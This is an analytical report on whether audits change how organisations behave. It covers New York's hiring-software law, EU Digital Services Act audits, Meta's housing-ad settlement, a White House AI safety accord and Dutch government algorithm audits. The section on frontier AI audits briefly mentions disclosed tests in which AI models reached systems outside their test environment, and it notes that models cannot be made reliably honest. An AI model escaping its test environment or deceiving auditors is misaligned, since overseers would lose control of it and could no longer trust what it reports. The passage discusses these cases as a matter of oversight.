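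Critics who allege audit washing go further than Power, because they accuse the auditee of exploiting the audit. HireVue publicized its audit through its own channels and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, advertised 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected people's photographs.

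A company can use an accurate but narrow audit for audit washing by presenting it as a verdict on the whole product. Paying the auditor from a central fund would not prevent this. It would be harder to do if someone other than the company published a clear statement of what the auditor did not examine.

### When hired auditors tell the truth

Private auditors can be accurate. The firms in Gujarat remained private businesses working for a fee, but they reported more truthfully when they could no longer lose a customer over an unfavorable report, the fee covered the work, and someone else repeated a sample of their measurements.

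Evidence from financial auditing suggests that re-checks can help even when the client controls the auditor's fee. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. One study reviewed by Raji and colleagues found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors it could not, who were mostly abroad. Another found that the inspections drove some weaker auditors out of the market. The two groups in the first study may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the tentative evidence on re-checks in Gujarat.

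Auditors can also benefit from a reputation for honesty. Those publicly recognized for accuracy tend to produce more accurate audits, particularly when they have a conflict of interest. Even in Gujarat's old market, there was some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But this was not enough to keep audits there honest, and the credit-rating agencies' record before the 2008 financial crisis suggests that having a few large, well-known firms is not enough either.

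In AI audits, measurements should be easy to re-check because a second tester can run the same test on the same version of a model, whereas a factory's smoke may have changed in the ten days since the auditor's visit. Judgements, such as whether a company's safety procedures are adequate, are much harder to re-check. Two competent reviewers may honestly disagree, so an overseer cannot dock an auditor's pay for every difference, and a lenient auditor has more room to please the client.

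## What have required and pledged audits changed at AI companies and online platforms?

New York City began enforcing its law on hiring software in July 2023. Since then, the EU's largest online platforms have published two full rounds of audit reports and part of a third, and Meta has had to meet numerical targets for its housing advertisements. In December 2026, six AI developers agreed to hire external safety auditors before the end of the year. With Meta's targets as the main exception, most audits so far have checked whether a company has the right procedures and documents, so they provide little evidence of how its products treat people.

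### Hiring software in New York

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool in New York City unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get that group's *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

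The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties that start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Later violations can cost $1,500 each, and every day of use counts as a new violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could therefore owe about $547,000. A fine that large would worry most companies if they expected the city to collect it.

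For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but this is not a compliance rate, because the law covers only tools that largely take over a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with nothing on its website is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the law, and the study's title refers to this problem.

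The city was not finding many breaches either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law. The department had found one breach among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential breaches at the same companies. If all of those were real, the department caught only about 6% of breaches even at the companies it chose to check.

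Otherwise the department relied on complaints, and it received two in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, especially if the employer has ignored its duty to tell them about the tool. Those who do want to complain may not get through, since three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

Even full compliance might not change how employers hire. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although publishing a low ratio could lead to a discrimination lawsuit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers only the software or the whole decision process around it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection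 in AI hiring systems*, list further difficulties, including unreliable data and the choice of which demographic groups to include. Their company, Eticas, built a tool for automating these audits.

Neither the students' search nor the Comptroller's audit measured whether applicants got fairer treatment. The threat of publicity may even discourage employers from publishing poor results, since they can probably avoid notice by posting nothing.

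### Yearly audits of online platforms in Europe

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire and pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they meet the Act's requirements. They must also publish the auditor's report. The requirements include handling reports of illegal content, protecting children, explaining how recommendations work, and assessing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections. The European Commission enforces the Act and can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

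Almost every platform has complied with the duty to have an audit. All 19 services in the first round published a report in late 2024. A year later, 23 of 25 did so, all except Temu and XNXX, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Compliance is far better than in New York, probably because the Commission publishes a list of the services that the duty covers, so a platform cannot decide for itself that it is exempt. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 as a very large search engine, so the scheme now covers an AI developer's best-known product.

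For each obligation, auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, or they give no opinion if they lack evidence. KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, compared the first two rounds.

| Obligation | Negative opinions, 2024 | Negative opinions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All obligations with an opinion | 11% | 6% |
| Offer a feed that does not rely on profiling | 22% | 0% |
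| Avoid manipulative design | about 26% | 5% |
| Give users reasons for restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
| Process reports of illegal content properly | 36% | 14% |
| Tell people promptly what came of their report | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |

The share of audit reports with a negative overall verdict barely changed, from 84% in the first round to 83% in the second, because failing a single obligation makes the whole verdict negative. Google's services failed their second audit despite meeting 331 of 352 obligations.

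The failure rate also depends on whether "partly compliant" conclusions count as failures. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, tabulates the first round differently, and her figures add up to 39 "not compliant" and 93 "partly compliant" conclusions out of 1,195. The failure rate is 11% if both count, the same as KPMG's share of negative opinions, and 3% if only the "not compliant" conclusions do.

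### What the opinions measure

Some individual results suggest that auditors' methods matter as much as platforms' conduct, so the fall from 11% to 6% may not mean that platforms behaved better. In the first round, Wikipedia was the only service to meet every obligation that applied to it, 77 in all. In the second, it had the highest share of negative opinions, although it had kept the same auditor. Wikipedia is unlikely to have gone from best to worst in a year. It is more likely that the auditor looked harder and that KPMG's method magnified the change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the Act and KPMG applied it to every obligation within that article.

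*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. One duty is to let users change how the platform chooses content for them. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY reported comparing recommendations before and after a change of settings. At Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the option was there and easy to find. At TikTok, KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period. KPMG was the most open about the limits of its test, and it therefore gave TikTok a negative conclusion, the worst result of the four platforms.

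The Act also bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Meta defined this by the age the user had given, and EY accepted that definition. EY reported that YouTube's system sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests.

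Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, which left EY little room to question Meta's definitions. The Digital Services Act, for instance, tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Meta defined this as seven infringements in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. EY audited Meta against that definition, and an audit deters a company much less when the company sets the standard itself.

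The large accounting firms also stated that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. Holznagel calls this a "white flag", since recommendation algorithms are one of the main risks the Act was meant to address. This lack of assurance also makes the absence of negative opinions on recommendations in 2025 less impressive. KPMG attributes the improvement mainly to platforms disclosing the main factors behind their recommendations, which helps users but does not mean the recommendations have changed.

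Some of the improvement does seem real, and its timing suggests that platforms were learning from audit findings. KPMG notes that companies often made changes, such as adding contact points and languages, only midway through the second audit period. Google's second period began in June 2024, and auditors were finishing the first reports that August. If the prospect of an audit had been enough, platforms would probably have made these changes before the first audit. The timing is only suggestive, because every large platform faced audits from the start, so there is no unaudited group for comparison.

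### Replacing a critical auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, was the only auditor to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced systemic risks. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), FTI criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting how many people see them, which X counted purely as a safeguard without assessing whether it also created risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, saying that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO.

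BDO withheld its opinion on matters the Commission was investigating, as an industry group it belongs to advises auditors to do. Zornetta's table lists nine "not compliant" conclusions for X in the first round. KPMG found no negative opinion on any individual obligation in the second round. Some of X's conduct may have improved between the two rounds, but the reports cannot show whether it did.

A platform may change auditors for good reasons, and some EU audit rules require it from time to time. FTI's report also favored X in places, finding that it gave researchers proper access to public data, although the Commission had already accused X of failing to do so. But other platforms will have noticed that X could reject an unwelcome finding and replace the auditor without immediate penalty.

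Auditors at other platforms had withheld opinions from the start. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions at Facebook because of Commission investigations, arguing that the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act. The practice means the audit cannot detect breaches where the regulator already suspects them. But a company under investigation has more to fear from the Commission than from an audit, so the loss of deterrence may be small.

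The Commission's investigations have had more visible consequences than the audits. KPMG counted 58 requests for information and 15 investigations opened by the end of 2025. One investigation had ended in a fine, of €120 million against X for breaching transparency rules, and two had ended in binding commitments. TikTok promised clearer labels on advertisements and a fuller public archive of them, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

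### Conduct after three rounds

Some third-round reports were still missing on 1 December 2026, so there is no complete tally to compare with KPMG's. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now measure their protection of children against guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. This gives auditors a standard that the platforms did not write. Pornhub, however, again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that they would move to less safe sites. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub expected the audit and the auditor found the breach, so deterrence failed here because the consequences of the finding were too weak.

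Two European Commission findings concern matters that Facebook's first auditor skipped. On 3 December 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had stayed largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram. Meta can still contest the finding. The same day, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) covered the Commission's demands on how users report illegal posts. A month earlier, Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported a similar demand that TikTok change its main feed.

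*The Digital Services Act*, by the civil-society groups EPD and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared the first and second sets of risk reports and found no meaningful change in how platforms described or addressed threats to elections and public debate. The comparison is based on what the companies wrote, so they could have done more than they reported.

Advertising to children is the clearest case of changed conduct. According to KPMG, several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether, although the law bans only those based on profiling. The ban is probably the main reason, but yearly audits may have made a blanket rule attractive, since it is much easier to prove that minors saw no advertisements than that none of the advertisements they saw relied on profiling.

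Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested what young TikTok users see. They set up three pairs of fake accounts, each with a "minor" and an "adult" who shared interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. The minors' accounts received few formal advertisements, and those showed no sign of profiling. But the minors' accounts also received influencers' paid posts and brands' own promotions, which closely matched their interests. This profiling was five to eight times stronger than in formal advertising to adults.

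The Act counts promotion as advertising only if the platform itself is paid for it, so an auditor could correctly report that TikTok obeyed the ban. Advertisers' use of influencers looks like displacement, but they may have preferred influencers all along. The study cannot rule this out because it used only three pairs of accounts and took no measurements from before the ban.

### Numerical targets for Meta's housing advertisements

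The US Department of Justice took a different approach with Meta. After ProPublica's investigations, Meta limited advertisers' ability to hide housing advertisements on Facebook from particular groups. But its software still determined who saw each advertisement, and researchers found in 2019 that it could skew the audience by race and sex even when the advertiser had not asked for it. In June 2022 Meta settled a lawsuit over this. It agreed to change the software and paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act and equal to about half a minute of its revenue that year.

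The settlement compares the people who were eligible to see an advertisement with those who actually saw it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 62% of the actual one, the gap is 12 points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap by sex to 10% or less in 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and the gap by estimated race or ethnicity to 10% or less in 81.0%. Guidehouse, a consultancy, had to verify the results, and Meta had to give it the information it needed. The settlement put Meta under a federal court's supervision until 27 June 2026.

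To meet the targets, Meta built the Variance Reduction System. After enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares them with the eligible audience and adjusts the bids that determine who sees it next. Meta also said it would extend the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, which the settlement did not require.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen and colleagues tested the system by buying advertisements as any customer could. They found that it reduced the gaps. This is better evidence of changed conduct than anything from New York or the platform audits, because people who did not work for Meta measured what the software did.

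Imana and colleagues also found that advertisers had to pay more for each person they reached, so the same budget brought a housing advertisement to fewer people. The settlement allowed this because it set targets for the gap but not for the number of people reached. It also counted views instead of individuals, so showing the same advertisement repeatedly to a few women could help balance an audience. The researchers tried another method that narrowed the gaps while reaching more people at lower cost, so the higher cost and smaller reach were avoidable.

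The payment was too small to explain why Meta complied, but the Department of Justice could have gone back to court if the new system had proved inadequate, and Meta had agreed to precise figures that left little to dispute. The case therefore supports enforceable targets with outside checks, but it is weaker evidence on whether audits deter by themselves. Unless the court extended its supervision, Meta has not had to prove its results to anyone since June 2026. Researchers could now test whether the gaps have widened again using only an ordinary advertiser's account.

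### The White House accord

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have made a looser promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

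The accord creates no legal duties and no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

The companies and the White House added deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for its safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, because the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has examined anything.

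The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In the *Fortune* article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and a clear statement of what each audit left out. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and could gain from rules that favour established auditors. But the criticism is sound, since the auditors of X and Facebook met more detailed rules and still withheld opinions on important questions.

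### Laws and proposals for frontier developers

US state law does not fill these gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

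The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for independent external evaluators. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

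Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep but secure access to information that companies do not publish. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers can tell a quick check from a thorough one. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Homewood and colleagues propose narrower reviews, which a company could start in a minimal version and expand later. Neither group reports testing whether its proposal changes how companies behave.

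### Will the prospect of these audits deter?

Audits can deter companies only if the companies expect them. Six of the companies have publicly promised an audit and set a date for hiring the auditor, so one that hires nobody will be easier to notice than a New York employer that does the same. But they have not promised to repeat the audit or publish its results. In Europe, the Commission can also require a developer to undergo an evaluation, although nobody yet knows how often it will use this power.

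For an audit to deter companies, they must also expect the auditor to find breaches. Some will be easy to find. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment, and an auditor with access to the logs and network settings could check for that. Other breaches will be harder to find because they involve parts of a system that a company may not show the auditor.

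Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran into this problem with the roughly 615,000 lines of recommendation code that X has published. They traced posts backwards from the user's screen and were stopped at 13 points where the code relied on a model, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, increasingly because X's language model, Grok, now helps with both tasks. A hired auditor could ask for the missing pieces, but the accord does not require the company to provide them.

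Repeated tests would also cover later versions of a model. Desai describes a new scheme that combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

Companies can change much of what an audit would cover. They can disconnect a test environment from the internet, run the tests they have promised, and record who approved a release. But because they cannot make a model reliably honest on demand, the threat of an audit will do less to correct failings such as dishonesty, though it might persuade a company to delay the model's release.

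The greatest doubt is whether the consequences of a finding would be serious enough to deter a company. Suppose that skipping a safety test lets a developer release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $500 million, and that an audit is certain to take place and has a 50% chance of detecting the omission. Under the deterrence condition, the penalty must exceed $1 billion. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, and the EU's maximum of 3% of yearly turnover reaches $1 billion only if the developer's turnover is above $33 billion. The accord has no fine. A bad report could still drive away customers or staff, or lead regulators to look more closely, but the auditor reports to the company's board, which may keep the findings private.

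The accord is more likely to reduce carelessness than to stop a company from skipping a test in order to release its model before a rival does. Carelessness saves a company very little, since checking the network settings before a test takes only hours, and in Telangana a performance rating alone was enough to get officials to make a modest extra effort.

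## What has happened when governments' own algorithms were audited?

Governments use algorithms to award benefits, look for fraud and decide where the police should patrol. An agency whose algorithm is examined by a state auditor cannot switch to a different auditor, as X did. But state auditors often have no power to punish. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for example, can publish its findings and make recommendations to ministers and parliament, but it can't fine an agency. It has examined algorithms several times since 2021, so the Dutch cases show what happens after an audit over an unusually long period.

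### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Court set out its requirements in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), 16 months before it published its findings on particular algorithms. Until then the government had no basic requirements for algorithms, according to the Court's English summary, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The Court had consulted many government organisations and drawn on existing laws and norms, so the requirements should not have surprised anyone.

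The requirements cover management, data and models, privacy, and IT security. For each requirement, the auditors judge how much risk remains after the agency's safeguards. An algorithm fails if a high risk remains on any of the most important ones. The Court (in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer) gives the detailed results in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022).

| Agency | What the algorithm helps it to do | Result |
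|---|---|---|
| Fines collection agency | Send traffic fines to the right address | Passed |
| Driver-testing agency | Judge whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alert municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed |
| Enterprise agency | Assess companies' claims for pandemic support | Failed, mainly on IT security |
| Benefits office | Award rent allowance | Failed, mainly on IT security |
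| Social Insurance Bank | Assess applications for a state pension | Failed, mainly on IT security |
| Police | Forecast where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points |
| Migration department | Find out whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several points |
| Identity data office | Check the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several points |

The Court picked algorithms that affect many people and that it thought most likely to have problems, so the failure rate of six in nine is weak evidence about Dutch government algorithms in general.

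All three algorithms that passed were technically simple. The identity data office, by contrast, had bought image-recognition software under a contract with few details about how it should work. The office could not check whether the software still worked properly or whether it rejected photographs of some groups more often than others. The auditors did not find that the software was biased in this way. In most of the nine cases, they looked for safeguards against bias but did not measure bias itself, so they could report only that they could not rule it out.

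The failures on IT security are the most informative about deterrence. Six agencies did not know whether only authorised staff could open or change the algorithm. The Court had checked such controls in its yearly audits for years and had kept finding problems. Agencies could expect the check and knew what it covered, but many still did not comply. This was probably because a bad result had few consequences for them, although some may also have lacked the staff to do better.

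### The government's response

The state secretary for digitalisation accepted the findings and promised to work on the shortcomings. She also asked the ministries' own IT and privacy officers whether the agencies could responsibly keep using the six algorithms in the meantime, and the officers said yes.

Several agencies disputed the Court's conclusions, and the Court called the replies from the police and the migration department worrying. The justice minister disagreed about the police. In the government's answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022), the minister points out that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective, and says that most of the others existed but the police had not documented them well enough. If that is right, the audit partly tested record-keeping. The migration department could not see how a simple search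 tool might be biased, but it promised to assess the tool's impact.

The Court promised to follow up on all its recommendations. The police are the best case for judging the results, because the Court later audited another of their algorithms.

### What the police changed

The Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which failed the audit in 2022, divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres and used past crime records to estimate where burglaries, street robberies and other offences were likely. If the police had watched some neighbourhoods more closely, those neighbourhoods could look more criminal in the records than they were. The Court found that the police had not checked for such bias or assessed the effect on privacy. They had also collected nationality data that the system did not use.

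The police did make some changes. After 2022 they stopped using neighbourhood statistics, such as income and household composition, in CAS. By June 2024 they had assessed its effect on human rights, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, but were still using it. They retired it in December 2025, three and a half years after the audit.

The audit may not have been the reason the police stopped using CAS. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme'*, the justice minister, van Weel (2026), attributes the decision to an internal quality review that the police had begun about 18 months earlier. The review concluded that CAS no longer met current standards and that repairing it would take more effort than it was worth. Nobody had established how much the system helped police work. Van Weel says that the police had changed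 CAS several times, partly because of concerns from groups such as Amnesty International, but does not mention the Court. The Court's audit could have helped prompt the internal review, but van Weel could have said so when explaining the decision to parliament.

In May 2026, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported on iTrechter in *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its yearly audit of the justice ministry. iTrechter is police software that searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for patterns that might indicate a crime. Motorway officers then decide whether to stop a car. The Court tested 48 risks against its 2021 framework and found that the police controlled most of them well or in part. For instance, a public prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year.

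But the police had never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires for iTrechter, even though the Court had pointed out four years earlier that CAS lacked one. They could easily have closed this gap if they had learned the general lesson or feared that the Court would look at another system. The police's procedure for approving profiles also did not consider indirect discrimination, which can occur when innocent behaviour that triggers an alert is more common in one group.

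The better overall result for iTrechter is hard to interpret, because it is a different system and may have had good safeguards before 2022. The police have also stopped using an algorithm that predicted which people would become violent, which was not among the nine algorithms the Court audited. In PrivacyWeb's *Politie stopt met algoritme dat voorspelt wie in de toekomst geweld gaat*, the criminologist Marc Schuilenburg complains that nobody had re-examined its risk factors in the ten years since they were invented.

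Repeated audits have had mixed results elsewhere in the justice ministry. In its audit for 2024, the Court criticised the prison service's control over who could use and change two IT systems for forensic care. A year later it found a clear improvement. But the ministry still had a large backlog of security approvals, which the minister blamed mainly on a shortage of staff. Ethical hackers hired by the ministry also kept finding the same three kinds of weakness. Follow-up audits evidently help some public bodies fix problems, but they do not resolve staff shortages.

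### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam used an algorithm to score welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. In 2021 the city's court of audit warned that the algorithm might be using factors such as gender and neighbourhood, as Compact reports. Rotterdam stopped using the algorithm that year.

Rotterdam responded much faster than the police did, but the auditor's warning may not have been the only cause. It came soon after the national childcare-benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and any Dutch city with a fraud algorithm had reason to be nervous in 2021. In 2023 journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published tests of the model, which they had obtained, and found that it rated women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch as riskier. The tests could confirm the auditor's concern, but because the city had already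 abandoned the model, they could not show whether its new way of choosing people was fairer.

A member of parliament asked the interior minister about algorithms in municipalities other than Rotterdam. The minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because municipalities are responsible for investigating their own systems. Other cities therefore had no new reason to expect an audit, although they could read about Rotterdam's embarrassment.

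### Did agencies that had not been audited change?

General deterrence predicts that agencies will change their behaviour when they see others audited. The Dutch education agency DUO is a discouraging example. DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and it used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. The profile gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. None of these factors is ethnicity, but using them can still lead an agency to check some ethnic groups more often.

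DUO was not among the nine agencies the Court audited, but it could have read the 2022 report, which recommended regular checks for bias and explained how apparently neutral data can produce it. DUO was still using its profile in June 2023, when Dutch journalists reported that the students it accused of fraud came disproportionately from migrant backgrounds. The education minister then halted use of the profile and commissioned PwC to investigate. In March 2024 PwC concluded that the fraud checks had indirectly discriminated, and the minister apologised. The government later set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

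A single agency is weak evidence about the others, and there is no good figure for them. In 2023, Parliament asked the Court what percentage of the government's algorithms fell short of its requirements. The Court replied in *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer betreffende overkoepelende / overige vragen* (2023) that it could not estimate this. The government had no complete list of its algorithms, and few agencies had added theirs to the public register.

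According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), the Court made its own count of AI systems the following year and found 433 that the government was using or had tested. The agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the register. Some of the 433 were experiments, which may have needed less scrutiny, and without an earlier count we can't tell whether things were improving. Still, an agency that fears an audit would be expected to assess its systems' risks first, and many agencies had not done so more than two years after the Court's report.

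The agencies may have judged their risk of being audited correctly. If the Court audited nine of these 433 systems at random each year, each system could expect an audit about once in 48 years. The Court selects systems by risk, so the most sensitive ones are more likely to be audited, but an agency with an ordinary system could reasonably assume that it would never be audited.

### DNA software that meets the standard

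In the Netherlands, the auditors wrote a fairly demanding standard and agencies failed it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a study of software that interprets mixed DNA samples, describes the opposite problem in American crime laboratories, which have met standards that demanded too little.

Suppose investigators find a shoe with DNA from three people on it. The software compares two explanations, such as that the suspect and two strangers left the DNA, or that three strangers did. It calculates how much better the first fits the evidence. Prosecutors can present this number, the *likelihood ratio*, to a jury. STRmix, one of the leading programs, was in use at 91 American laboratories by March 2025, and its makers said it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

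Before a laboratory uses such a program in real cases, it has to test it on its own equipment and samples. The study treats these tests as audits. They are weak audits because the laboratory, though it did not write the software, wants to use it. The standard ASB 018, published in 2020, specifies what the tests should cover. One aim is to establish the limits within which the software is reliable, such as how many people's DNA a sample may contain.

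In at least two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits the laboratory had established in its own tests. In another case, the judge treated compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

The researchers examined five publicly available test reports. All five could count as compliant, yet none set limits on the software's use based on the errors found. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures. They mostly tested the software by itself, although its output also depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The reports also left out details an outsider would need to check the results.

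The study attributes this to the wording of the standard, which leaves important terms undefined and requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters. A laboratory can satisfy that with little or no testing. It also has a motive to avoid testing, because every limit it sets gives a defence lawyer grounds to challenge its evidence. Under such a standard, even an audit that was certain to happen and carried heavy penalties would deter very little, because a laboratory can comply without doing the difficult part of the work.

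Five reports are a small sample, and laboratories that publish their reports may differ from those that do not. The study shows that a judge can learn little about the software's reliability from a laboratory's compliance with the standard, but it does not show that the software gives wrong answers.

### Hiding race from prosecutors

A law California passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to decide initially whether to charge someone without knowing the person's race. They read a version of the police report that leaves out names, skin colour and any mention of race. State regulators encouraged prosecutors to use AI to produce these versions, provided that somebody validated the software first.

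*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tests bc2, a program that the researchers developed themselves. It uses a language model to find and remove the information. The researchers collected 4,879 police reports from 42 states through public-records requests and selected 1,067 longer ones that no one had already redacted. A second, more powerful language model looked for anything bc2 had missed, and people checked a sample of the second model's answers so that the researchers could correct for its mistakes.

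Of the redacted reports, 3.3% still contained something the law requires to be removed, compared with 98.2% of the originals. The researchers had used errors found during the work to improve the program, which cut its failure rate by nearly 80%. If that figure refers to the same measure, the rate fell from around 16% to 3.3%.

Few other cases in this field have such clear measurements before and after a repair. But this case is evidence of learning, not deterrence, because Walia and her co-researchers wanted their program to work, knew how to change it and had no reason to fear their own findings. It was also not strictly an audit. An outside auditor who found the same errors might have had the same effect if the developers were equally willing, but this case gives no reason to expect that of a developer with something to hide.

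The validation also shows how much ordinary users overlook. Prosecutors' offices that used bc2 in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in only about 0.7% of police reports. Their reports may have been easier to redact than the test sample, which the researchers chose to contain a lot of information about race. But a prosecutor reading a redacted report in a hurry is unlikely to notice every leftover clue, so a low complaint rate is weak evidence that such a system works.

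The researchers also tested the law's own requirements, which is unusual. A report that satisfied the law could still reveal a suspect's probable race, for example through the name of a neighbourhood. An auditor who checked only compliance would have missed such clues. When bc2 also removed locations and further physical descriptions, it eliminated 43.1% of the remaining clues, measured by how well a model could predict the suspect's race. Neither test measured whether prosecutors now charge people more fairly.

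Not every county has obeyed the law, either. When the researchers asked California's 58 counties in early 2025, shortly after the law took effect, 29 said they used bc2 and 17 said they used something else. Five admitted that they were not complying, and seven did not answer. Some of the five may have just been late, but they do not seem to have worried much about admitting noncompliance in writing.

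### Retired systems and missing cases

The agencies running CAS, Rotterdam's fraud model and DUO's risk profile all switched them off. Only bc2 had a repair whose effect was measured. Switching a system off is a clear consequence and easy to verify, but officials still have to choose where to patrol and whose claim to check, and they can be biased too. The Court's 2022 report cites an investigation which found that some Dutch tax officials had linked fraud risk to people's nationality and appearance. Reviews of human decisions often miss such patterns, so an agency that replaces an algorithm with its staff's judgement may make the bias harder to detect without reducing it.

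It can also make the work slower. The Dutch benefits office used a risk model to pick out the applications most likely to contain errors, but suspended it in 2020 because it breached privacy law. The Court noted that the office would need more people to do the same checks by hand. None of the follow-ups on the three retired systems measured whether decisions were fairer or more accurate without them.

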